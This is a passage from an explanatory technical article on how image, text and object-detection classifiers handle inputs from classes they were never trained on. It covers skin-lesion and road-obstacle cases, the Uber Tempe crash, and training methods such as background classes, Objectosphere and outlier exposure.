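Combalia and colleagues suspect that color explains many of these errors, because basal cell carcinomas are pink, as were most of the unlisted conditions. The algorithms also labeled 31 percent of normal variations in skin color as melanoma. The winning team had collected its own images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train for the ninth category, but the top algorithm recognized only 1.6 percent of the unlisted conditions.

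Eighteen dermatologists also classified a sample of the test images. They recognized 26 percent of the unlisted conditions, compared with an average of 6 percent for the algorithms. The algorithms did better than the dermatologists on most of the listed conditions. A hospital that compared the two only on listed conditions could conclude that the algorithms were safer.

If doctors had followed the algorithms, many patients would have had unnecessary biopsies. This is a projection, because the teams were labeling archived images and no doctor acted on the labels. The systems are also several years old. Newer ones may do better, but the results from Alptekin and colleagues can't show this because the researchers left out the images that would test it.

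An unlisted disease can also be more serious than the listed ones. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a hypothetical clinic that has no CT scanner and therefore records its lung cancer patients as having asthma or pneumonia. A classifier trained on the clinic's records would repeat the mistake. Testing it on more of those records would not expose the error, because the wrong diagnoses would count as correct.

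### Customer requests and anonymous texts

Customer service programs often begin by sorting each message by intent, such as "check my balance" or "report a lost card". Suppose a bank's program has only these two intents and a customer wants to dispute a charge. If the program labels the message "report a lost card", it might block a card that the customer still needs. The customer will probably notice the mistake, even if the bank doesn't.

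In authorship attribution, these errors may go unnoticed. If an investigator has writing samples from three suspects but a fourth person wrote the anonymous letter, a classifier without a reject option names whichever suspect writes most like the author. The investigator doesn't know who wrote the letter, so the answer looks no different from a correct one.

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, studied both tasks with systems that can reject a text. For intents they used CLINC150, a collection of requests covering 150 intents, along with requests that fit none of them. For authorship they built a test that includes texts by authors outside the candidate list. Besides false acceptances, such systems can make false rejections, where they label a candidate's text unknown, and misidentifications, where they attribute it to another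 candidate.

The researchers tested whether measures of uncertainty could pick out the errors for a person to check. They scored each measure from 0, for choosing texts at random, to 1, for finding all the errors first. The authorship test used a threshold at which the system accepted half of the texts by outsiders. A measure based only on how ambiguous the text itself was scored 0.15, little better than chance. A measure that also included how close the text was to the boundaries between candidates, and to the boundary for rejection, scored 0.51. On customer intents, the two measures scored 0.52 and 0.73.

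An outsider's text can be unambiguous, which helps explain why ambiguity alone is a weak warning sign. But the scores combine all three kinds of error, so they don't show how many false acceptances a reviewer would catch. They also come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how often a real customer gets the wrong service or an investigator accuses the wrong person.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

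The car's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labeled her a pedestrian. Because that label was available, the crash is not an example of a missing class, but it shows what can happen when a system has an "unknown" output.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
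|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and driving in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving in the car's lane, directly in its path |

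The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. Every time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object as she walked steadily across the road.

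At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the label was "other", the software planned to pass the supposedly stationary object on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to then hold back braking for one second, to avoid violent maneuvers after false alarms. After that second, the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

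The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than classification, because she was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

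In its findings, the NTSB treated misclassification as a risk that Uber should have managed. The investigators expected an experimental system to misidentify some objects, and they faulted Uber for not having enough other protection when it did. For example, Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

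The "other" label did little to protect her because the software assumed that an object with that label would stay where it was, so the prediction would have been wrong even if the label had never changed. Yet a few successive positions are enough to show that something is crossing a road, whatever it is. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included many other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the better handling of labels contributed.

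## Why do most classifiers have no "unknown" output?

Adding a fourth output called "unknown" to the food app would take a small change to its code. Yet *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading image classifiers still don't detect unknown inputs as a standard part of their design. The same is true of systems such as CLIP, which match images to written labels. Some reasons are technical, and others come from how researchers collect data and score results.

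### An output that is never correct

Suppose the developers add an "unknown" output but keep the same training photographs, all of which show pizza, quiche or salad. "Unknown" is then never the correct answer, so training drives its probability toward zero.

To see why, write out the cross-entropy loss for one photograph:

loss = −log p(correct) = −z(correct) + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The sum runs over all the outputs, including "unknown". The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. The "unknown" logit appears only inside the sum, so its gradient is

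exp(z(unknown)) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) = p(unknown)

This gradient is the output's softmax probability, which is always positive, so every photograph pushes the logit down. For the correct class, the term −z(correct) adds −1, making the gradient p(correct) − 1. This is always negative, so the photograph pushes that logit up. The table shows the gradients for a photograph of a pizza.

| Output | Logit | Probability | Gradient | Effect on the logit |
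|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 4 | 0.81 | −0.19 | Rises |
| Quiche | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Falls |
| Salad | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Falls |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Falls |

Training raises the logits for quiche and salad when their own photographs come up, but no photograph is labeled "unknown", so training only lowers its logit. The logit falls more and more slowly, because each decrease gets smaller as the probability of "unknown" shrinks.

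Training changes the logits only indirectly, through the network's weights. The gradient for the constant in the "unknown" logit is p(unknown), and the gradient for the weight on each feature is p(unknown) times that feature. ReLU outputs are never negative, so no training photograph raises the constant or any of these weights. Lowering them reduces the "unknown" logit for any given set of features, including those of a selfie.

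Richard and Lippmann showed in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991) that a network's outputs estimate class probabilities. No training image has the label "unknown", so zero is the right estimate for it.

### Holding the extra output fixed

The derivation assumes that training can change the "unknown" logit. Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, avoided the problem by making it a constant. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe the method, which adds a fixed term to the denominator of softmax:

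pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(α) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The constant α works like the logit of an extra output that training never updates. Matan and colleagues interpreted this output as "none of the above".

Ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.976 to both the pizza, with logits of 6, 2 and 1, and the selfie, with logits of −4, −8 and −9. If α is 0, the extra term is 1. The pizza's exponentials add up to about 413.5, so adding 1 only lowers its confidence to 0.973. The selfie's add up to only 0.019, so the probability of "pizza" falls to 0.018 and "none of the above" gets 0.98. The extra term makes the probabilities depend on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect in ordinary softmax.

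This helps only if unknown inputs produce low logits. The fixed term makes training raise the logits of known inputs above α, but no training example lowers the logits of a selfie. Training can also raise the constants in all the known logits together, which has the same effect as lowering α. The term also would not have helped with the dogs whose features matched those of cats, or with the watermelon, whose "apple" logit of 23 is far above any reasonable α.

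A later digit reader, LeNet-5, dealt with part of this problem. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, gave each class a template and had each output measure the squared distance between the input's features and that template. A large output therefore means a poor match. Their training method also allowed for a "rubbish" class with a fixed score:

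p(rubbish) = exp(−j) / (exp(−j) + exp(−y₁) + … + exp(−yₙ))

Here yᵢ is the distance to the template of class i, and j is a positive constant. If j is 10, a clear digit at a distance of 2 from its own template and 40 from the others has a 0.03 percent probability of being rubbish. For a scribble at a distance of 30 or more from every template, that probability is almost 100 percent. LeCun and colleagues preferred such outputs partly because character readers also have to reject marks that aren't characters. A scribble whose features happen to fall near a template would still pass as a digit.

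### No sample of everything else

Developers can also keep the extra output in use by training it on its own examples. The usual objection is that unknown classes are unlimited, so any collection of examples omits most of them. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) concludes that nobody can train a system to recognize unknown unknowns.

Unknown images are hard to learn as a class because they are varied as well as numerous. The possible photographs of pizza are also unlimited, but a network trained on a few thousand of them recognizes new ones because pizzas look alike. Selfies, bicycles and tax forms have nothing in common except that they are missing from the list. What counts as unknown also depends on the list, so if the developers add apple tart as a fourth dish, tarts stop being unknown without looking any different.

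A further difficulty, as Dhamija, Günther and Boult point out, is that an extra class for unknown inputs requires the network to give them all similar features, even though some resemble pizza and others resemble salad.

A trained "unknown" output can still be useful despite the limits these objections identify. An app that recognized only selfies and receipts as unknown would avoid many errors. Bendale and Boult accept that developers can always train an "other" class, and object only that its examples can't cover everything.

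Some developers do include an "unknown" output. In *Evaluating approaches for supervised semantic labeling* (2018), Rümmele, Tyshetskiy and Collins built programs that label database columns by meaning, such as "person's name" or "date of birth". They added an "unknown" class for columns that fit no label, such as the date a company was founded. They expected this class to catch new kinds of column too, and wanted a user to check the columns assigned to it. However, only two of the five collections they used for testing contained any unknown columns.

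### What benchmarks reward

The best-known test of image classifiers measures their accuracy on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, counting a refusal to answer as an error. Accuracy on this set is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the food app labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, all of them showing known dishes. A second version can answer "unknown" and does so for 50 of the photographs, of which the first version labeled 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly. The second version gives 80 wrong labels instead of 100, but its accuracy is 87% instead of 90%. It would have the higher accuracy if the test also included 100 inputs that match no label on the list and it answered "unknown" for 80 of them.

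| Test set | Accuracy without "unknown" | Accuracy with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known inputs | 900 / 1,000 = 90.0% | 870 / 1,000 = 87.0% |
| 1,000 known and 100 unknown inputs | 900 / 1,100 = 81.8% | 950 / 1,100 = 86.4% |

On the test with only known inputs, the app's accuracy would stay at 90 percent even if it refused only the photographs that it would have mislabeled. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal.

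ImageNet accidentally includes some unknown inputs, but its scoring would penalize a classifier for answering "unknown". Volkov and colleagues relabeled the validation set and found that 3.8 percent of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Each of these images still has one of the 1,000 labels. One photograph of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, is labeled "electric ray", so a classifier has to repeat that mistake to be scored as correct.

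The exact share of images with no correct label on the list is uncertain. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports about 5 percent for the images of 625 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked the 2,597 validation images that the relabeling had not assigned to any class. They confirmed that 655 have no correct label on the list, found a listed object in 962, and could not decide on the other 980. Between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of the validation set would therefore have no correct label, depending on how many of those 980 also lack one.

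The recheck also suggests why few test sets include unknown inputs on purpose. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing none of the 1,000 classes, but 197 of these did show one. To label an image "unknown", an annotator has to rule out every class on the list instead of recognizing just one.

Better incentives alone would not be enough. Entrants in the skin-image competition were asked to include a category for unlisted conditions, and the best algorithms still missed most of them.

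### The cost of refusing

Engineers considered letting classifiers decline to answer long before ImageNet. In 1957, C. K. Chow analyzed machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of naming it. He worked out when rejecting a character is better than risking an error.

Around 1990, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read digits from zip codes on US mail. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues argue in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that users care less about the raw error rate than about how many digits the system must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their system accepted a digit only if the network's strongest output was high, its second strongest was low, and the gap between the two was large.

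Without rejections, the network misread 3.4 percent of the 2,707 test digits, or about 92. To cut the error rate to 1 percent, it had to reject 5.7 percent, or about 154. That removed roughly 65 errors, so the network had read almost 90 of the rejected digits correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test digits themselves, so the network would probably have had to reject a somewhat larger share of new mail to reach the same error rate.

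This may be a good tradeoff for a post office, which can pass rejected digits to a clerk. For the food app, each unnecessary rejection means a user photographs a real quiche and gets no answer.

Other researchers of the period also studied rejection. Garris and Wilson compared a simple threshold on the strongest output with a second network that learned from all the outputs when to reject (*Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*). Bromley and Denker added images of things that weren't digits to the training data (*Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, 1993). LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared digit readers and reported their accuracy and, where available, the share of digits that a system had to reject (*Learning Algorithms for Classification*). The usual ImageNet score doesn't include a rejection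 rate.

Much of this work was about choosing between known digits, as when a sloppy 4 looks like a 9. In practice, this doubt overlapped with doubt about whether an image showed a digit at all. About half of the errors on the zip codes came from separating neighboring digits incorrectly, so some images may have shown only a piece of a digit.

### The background class in object detectors

Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, can't avoid the problem, because most of the many regions they examine in each image contain nothing of interest. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that some early detectors assigned every region to a known class. This produced so many false detections that researchers abandoned the design.

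Later detectors reject regions in several ways. Faster R-CNN has an extra background class, which it learns from regions without a labeled object. RetinaNet gives each class a separate yes-or-no score, so all the scores can be low at once. YOLO first estimates whether a region contains any known object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that this estimate is also high for many unknown objects.

A background class avoids the problem with the food app's fourth output, because "background" is the correct answer for many training regions. Its examples also take almost no effort to collect, since every photograph with boxes around a few objects has plenty of regions outside the boxes.

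The background class does well on its own benchmark because the training and test examples come from the same source. The standard collection PASCAL VOC, for example, has labels for 20 classes, including cows and horses. Suppose its farm photographs also show fences and haystacks. The detector learns to treat these as background, and the test photographs contain more of them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult remark that on such datasets the training background represents what the detector must reject "by construction". Photographs from other sources may contain objects that the training background does not represent.

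PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes, and elephant is not one of them. In one photograph of elephants, a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC wrongly detected a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. A RetinaNet detected a cow with a score of 0.77. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows Faster R-CNN labeling a zebra as a horse with high confidence. Researchers picked these images to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

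Standard test scores don't show which errors come from unknown objects, because they count a false detection the same way whether it comes from an unknown animal or a patch of grass. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) adds that even tests designed for unknown objects didn't separate objects that had appeared in the background of training images from entirely new ones.

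Detectors can also report a known class when "background" is more probable. Dhamija and colleagues note that "background" often gets a higher probability than the correct class even when the region shows a known object, so detectors compare the probability of each known class with a threshold instead of choosing the most probable output. If a region gets 0.6 for background and 0.3 for cow, and the threshold is 0.2, the detector reports a cow. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), developers usually set this threshold to get the best score on test images of known classes.

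Even when the background class works, the detector ignores an unfamiliar animal on a road just as it ignores the empty road beside it, instead of reporting the animal as unknown. A detector that reported unknown objects would need a definition of "object", since a photograph may contain hundreds of things without a label, down to buttons and door handles. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) narrows the task to unknown members of a chosen group, such as animals or vehicles. Reporting unknowns also brings new errors. The method in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) correctly marked a goat as unknown where Faster R-CNN reported a cow, but in other images it reported unknown objects that may not have been there.

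### Technical necessity or convention?

The gradient argument applies only when every training example belongs to a known class and training can freely adjust the "unknown" output. Under those conditions, training only pushes that output down. Matan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the output at a constant, and detector developers did so by training on background regions. Bendale and Boult added an "unknown" output to already trained networks without using any unknown examples. Omitting the output is therefore mostly a convention, and developers have little reason to change it when a test counts every refusal as an error.

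Making an "unknown" output reliable is technically hard, and the elephant example shows that a background class with a huge number of examples does not solve the problem. There is also a practical case for letting developers who use a classifier decide when it should refuse to give a label, because a post office and a food app should not refuse equally often. But a standard ImageNet classifier gives them 1,000 probabilities that sum to one, and unless they add a way to reject inputs, their users will always get a label.

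## What happens when an "unknown" class is trained from examples?

The makers of the food app can photograph things that aren't pizza, quiche or salad and train on those photographs too. They can add a fourth label, "unknown", for these photographs, or keep the three labels and train the network to give each one low confidence when it is shown such a photograph. Developers without such photographs can make artificial ones.

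### A background class

With a background class, training on each photograph of a pet or a receipt raises the "unknown" logit, so training no longer only pushes that logit toward zero. Dhamija and colleagues describe the method as an extension of the fixed term α that Matan and colleagues added to softmax. A background class replaces α with a logit that the network computes for each input.

The difference between a fixed and a learned "unknown" logit matters when an unknown input produces a high logit for a known class. Suppose a selfie produces logits of 6, 2 and 1, the same as a clear photograph of a pizza. With α fixed at 0, the probability of "pizza" is 0.973. If the network has learned to give selfies an "unknown" logit of 9, the probability of "pizza" falls to 0.05 and that of "unknown" is 0.95.

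In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija and colleagues designed two losses that use the same examples without an extra output for the unknown class, so unknown inputs don't all need to have similar features.

### Training for equal probabilities

The Entropic Open-Set loss keeps the usual penalty for known examples and has a different one for unknown examples:

known example: loss = −log p(correct)

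unknown example: loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The penalty for an unknown example is lowest when all n probabilities are equal. Suppose the app is shown a selfie and gives "pizza" a probability of 0.976 and the other two classes 0.018 and 0.007. The penalty is about 3.0, compared with a minimum of 1.1 when each probability is one third. The gradient for each logit is pᵢ − 1/n, so training on this selfie lowers the "pizza" logit and raises the other two until all three are equal.

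If a network's logits are weighted sums of its features with no added constant, the network can make the logits equal by setting every feature to zero. Unknown images already tend to produce smaller features than known ones, and this loss widens the gap. But other combinations of features can also give equal logits, and a small change to one of those may make the network highly confident again.

Their Objectosphere loss therefore adds a penalty based on the length of the feature vector, ‖F‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features:

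known example: extra loss = λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²

unknown example: extra loss = λ × ‖F‖²

Here ξ is the minimum length for known examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If ξ is 10, a pizza with a feature length of 4 adds 36λ to the loss, and a pizza with a length of 12 adds nothing. A selfie with a length of 4 adds 16λ, and would add nothing only if its length were zero. After training, developers can also multiply the confidence by the feature length, so that an input gets a high detection score only when both are high.

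### Digits, letters and Devanagari

To compare the methods, the researchers trained a small network to read MNIST digits, with handwritten Latin letters as the training unknowns. They then tested it on 10,032 characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. In a second experiment, they trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, using half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 as training unknowns and the other half as test unknowns.

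The table shows the share of known images that each network both accepted and labeled correctly, with the threshold set to accept 1 percent of the test unknowns.

| Known classes | Test unknowns | Plain softmax | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 0.078 | 0.753 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.929 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
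| CIFAR-10 | Held-back CIFAR-100 classes | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.507 |

The result for Devanagari depends partly on the strict threshold. With a looser threshold that let the network accept 10 percent of the Devanagari characters, plain softmax reached 0.901 and Objectosphere reached 0.979.

The gains were much smaller for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than plain softmax on house numbers. Multiplying the confidence by the feature length gave the best results, but only reached 0.433 on the CIFAR-100 classes and 0.545 on house numbers. Latin letters and Devanagari characters are both pen strokes on an empty background, so a network can probably learn from one how to reject the other, while photographs of unrelated objects have less in common.

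### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used much larger and more varied collections of training unknowns, which they call outliers. For a classifier, their loss is:

loss = average over known examples of [−log p(correct)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* that this loss is essentially the Entropic Open-Set loss with a more convenient way to weight the unknown examples.

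Hendrycks and colleagues mostly trained finished classifiers for a few more rounds. For outliers, they used photographs from the web with the CIFAR classifiers, images from about 22,000 ImageNet categories with classifiers of larger photographs, and sentences from Wikipedia with text classifiers. They removed images that overlapped with their tests. The table shows the AUROC with confidence as the detection score, averaged over several kinds of unknown input.

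| Known classes | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (365 types of scene) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Training with outliers also improved detection of inputs quite unlike them. For example, a classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers learned to detect emojis. But when the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unknowns.

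### Cups, skyscrapers and hamsters

Dhamija and colleagues also found that the choice of training unknowns matters. Training a digit classifier with CIFAR photographs as unknowns did not help it reject letters, but training it with letters did help it reject CIFAR photographs. Letters resemble digits, so to reject them the network has to learn what distinguishes a digit from other pen strokes. It doesn't need to learn this to reject a photograph of a truck.

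Li and colleagues show how badly an "unknown" class can work when its examples are poorly chosen. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class, and tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. As with the cats and dogs, the network may have learned little more than what an animal looks like.

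They conclude that a background class works only if its training examples are very similar to the unknowns that appear in use, which they think is often unrealistic. But two classes are a tiny sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. The experiment shows that a narrow sample leaves gaps, but it doesn't show how large the gaps would be with hundreds of varied classes.

### Unknowns that look too much like known classes

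Van den Bergh and colleagues found that choosing unknowns as close as possible to the known classes can do damage, even if letters protect a digit reader better than photographs do. They compared the methods on a small CIFAR test and on three ImageNet splits of increasing difficulty. In the middle and hardest splits, the training unknowns closely resemble the known classes.

The table gives the percentage of known images that a network accepts and labels correctly, averaged over all false acceptance rates from 0 to 100 percent. PostMax is a detection score that accounts for feature length.

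| Test | Detection score | Plain training | Background class | Outlier exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | Confidence | 90.4 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, easiest | Confidence | 75.6 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet, middle | Confidence | 64.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, middle | PostMax | 68.8 | 71.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet, hardest | Confidence | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
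| ImageNet, hardest | PostMax | 78.9 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

On the CIFAR test, all three methods gained almost 6 points and performed about equally well. On the hardest ImageNet split, none of them improved on plain training when the score was confidence. With PostMax, the background class gained 0.8 points, while outlier exposure and Objectosphere lost about 2. The researchers averaged five runs for CIFAR but report no average over runs for ImageNet, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence.

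They attribute the losses to what they call magnitude collapse. Suppose the food app's developers use apple tarts as training unknowns. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere both shrink the tarts' features. Quiches have similar features, so theirs shrink too, until the network can no longer separate quiches from unknown inputs or from other dishes. A score that relies on feature length, such as PostMax, can then make this confusion worse.

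A background class works against this collapse because the network has to give tarts a high probability of "unknown", which requires a long feature vector. Without bias terms, each logit is the length of that vector multiplied by a factor that depends on the class's weights and the vector's direction. With two outputs, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 between the logits. If the two factors differ by 0.2, the vector's length must be at least 23.

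The researchers reproduced the effect with handwriting, using digits as known classes and the letters a to m as training unknowns. With plain training, the network accepted and correctly labeled 94 to 98 percent of the 1s, depending on the detection score. The range fell to 66 to 87 percent with outlier exposure, 58 to 89 percent with Objectosphere, and 67 to 95 percent with a background class, presumably because a 1 looks like an "i" or an "l". But all three methods improved the results for 9, which resembles a "g", so resemblance alone doesn't determine which classes get worse results.

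These results reverse the ranking from 2018, when Objectosphere beat the background class on both digits and photographs. They also give developers reason to be wary of small tests, where the training unknowns rarely resemble the known classes closely enough to cause a collapse.

### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

Li and colleagues raise a second objection, about inputs that do have a correct label. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested both under covariate shift, where the test images showed the same classes but came from other collections or had added noise, blur, snow or fog.

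Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unknown input, though not of MNIST digits. But it lowered accuracy on the shifted images by over 10 percent, and also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A network that has learned to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when it sees an unfamiliar photograph may do the same for a truck in fog. The food app could do this with a pizza photographed by candlelight.

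Hendrycks and colleagues also used a λ of 0.5, chosen to have a negligible effect on accuracy. But they usually added outliers only for the last 10 rounds of training, whereas Li and colleagues trained for 100. The damage may therefore depend on how developers apply the method, but testing on ordinary images would not reveal damage that appears under covariate shift.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a detector can also overfit to differences in style between the datasets that supply its known and unknown examples. If every training image of a pizza came from a phone and every receipt from an office scanner, the food app could learn to reject scans. Some methods reduce this risk by starting with a mixed, unlabeled collection, such as the app's own uploads, then grouping similar images and picking out those that probably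 show known classes.

Systems that train without outside examples can also reject familiar things in a new style. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The "pizza" classifier learns to separate pizzas from all the other dishes. The other dishes are more numerous and varied, so the boundary ends up close to the training pizzas, and an unusual pizza may fall outside it.

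As a remedy, Wang and colleagues divide the training images by both style and class, and favor changes to the network that help several of these groups at once. They report better results than earlier methods when unknown classes are present, and competitive accuracy on known classes. The method needs training images in several styles, and their work leaves open whether outlier exposure could be used without losing accuracy.

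### Artificial unknowns

Developers can also make their own unknowns and place them close to the known classes. One method, VOS, works with features instead of images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes it as fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and drawing artificial examples from the distribution's edges. If a feature is usually between 4 and 6 for pizzas, an artificial unknown might have a value of 8. The network then learns to tell the artificial features from the real ones.

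Other methods sample features without assuming they follow a bell curve, or mix rotated copies of the same image. *BootOOD* (2025) makes its artificial features from those of known images. It avoids real outliers, arguing that even a carefully chosen collection may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect near unknowns, and that accommodating a wide variety of outliers can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

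Placeholder classes are extra outputs reserved for classes that have no training examples. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) treats an unknown class as the extreme case of a rare class, one with no examples, and notes that placeholders can improve open-set recognition. Ordinary training would push a placeholder's output toward zero, so it needs a separate training signal. For example, developers can train the placeholder to have the second-highest probability on every image from a known class, so that it may rank first when no known class fits well.

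Artificial examples help only if they are realistic enough. Wang and colleagues observe that generated images of unknown classes have often been unrealistic, making them less useful for complex datasets. Better image generators can now realistically place a penguin on a road, for example.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used examples of unknown objects to train object detectors for driving. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90. An image generator added these to street photographs, either on empty road or in place of cars and other known objects. A second program then checked each result and drew a box around the new object. The check was necessary because the generator sometimes added another car instead of the requested object, which would have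 trained the detector to label cars as unknown.

The finished set had 10,702 images, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial unknowns. The researchers used it to train detectors with one extra output for unknown objects, then tested them on photographs of real obstacles. The table shows one detector's results on RoadObstacle, a test with 557 obstacles. The detector trained only on known objects got credit for any obstacle it found, whatever label it assigned.

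| Training | Obstacles found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | 142 (25.5%) | 144 |
| Artificial features (VOS) | 16 (2.9%) | 17 |
| Objects painted into photographs | 474 (85.2%) | 471 |

VOS teaches a detector to classify regions it has already picked out, but not to pick out unfamiliar objects. Training on the painted objects teaches it to do both. However, about half of the detections from that training were false, which would be a serious problem if a car braked for each one. The detector also did less well on RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs taken from other viewpoints, where it found 57 percent of the unknown objects. The detector's average precision on known objects, a standard measure of how well it finds objects while avoiding false detections, fell from 40.8 to 38.8 out of 100.

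Ilyas and colleagues studied autonomous driving, which Li and colleagues had named as a setting where the unknowns are different every time. They tested whether their detector needed training on the same types of object that appeared in the test. Of the 90 types on their training list, 20 also appeared in the test photographs. Removing those 20 from training lowered the average precision on RoadObstacle from 48.7 to 47.2, while removing 20 other types lowered it to 48.3. With another detector and a different test, average precision fell from 29.2 to 25.6 without the matching types and to 25.1 without the others. Variety seems to matter more than a close match, which weakens the conclusion from the hamster experiment, at least for obstacles on roads.

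The detector didn't need a huge number of unknowns either. With a quarter of the painted images, average precision on RoadObstacle was already 46.4, up from 12.0 with none, and precision on known objects fell by only 0.4 points.

### When training on unknown examples is sound

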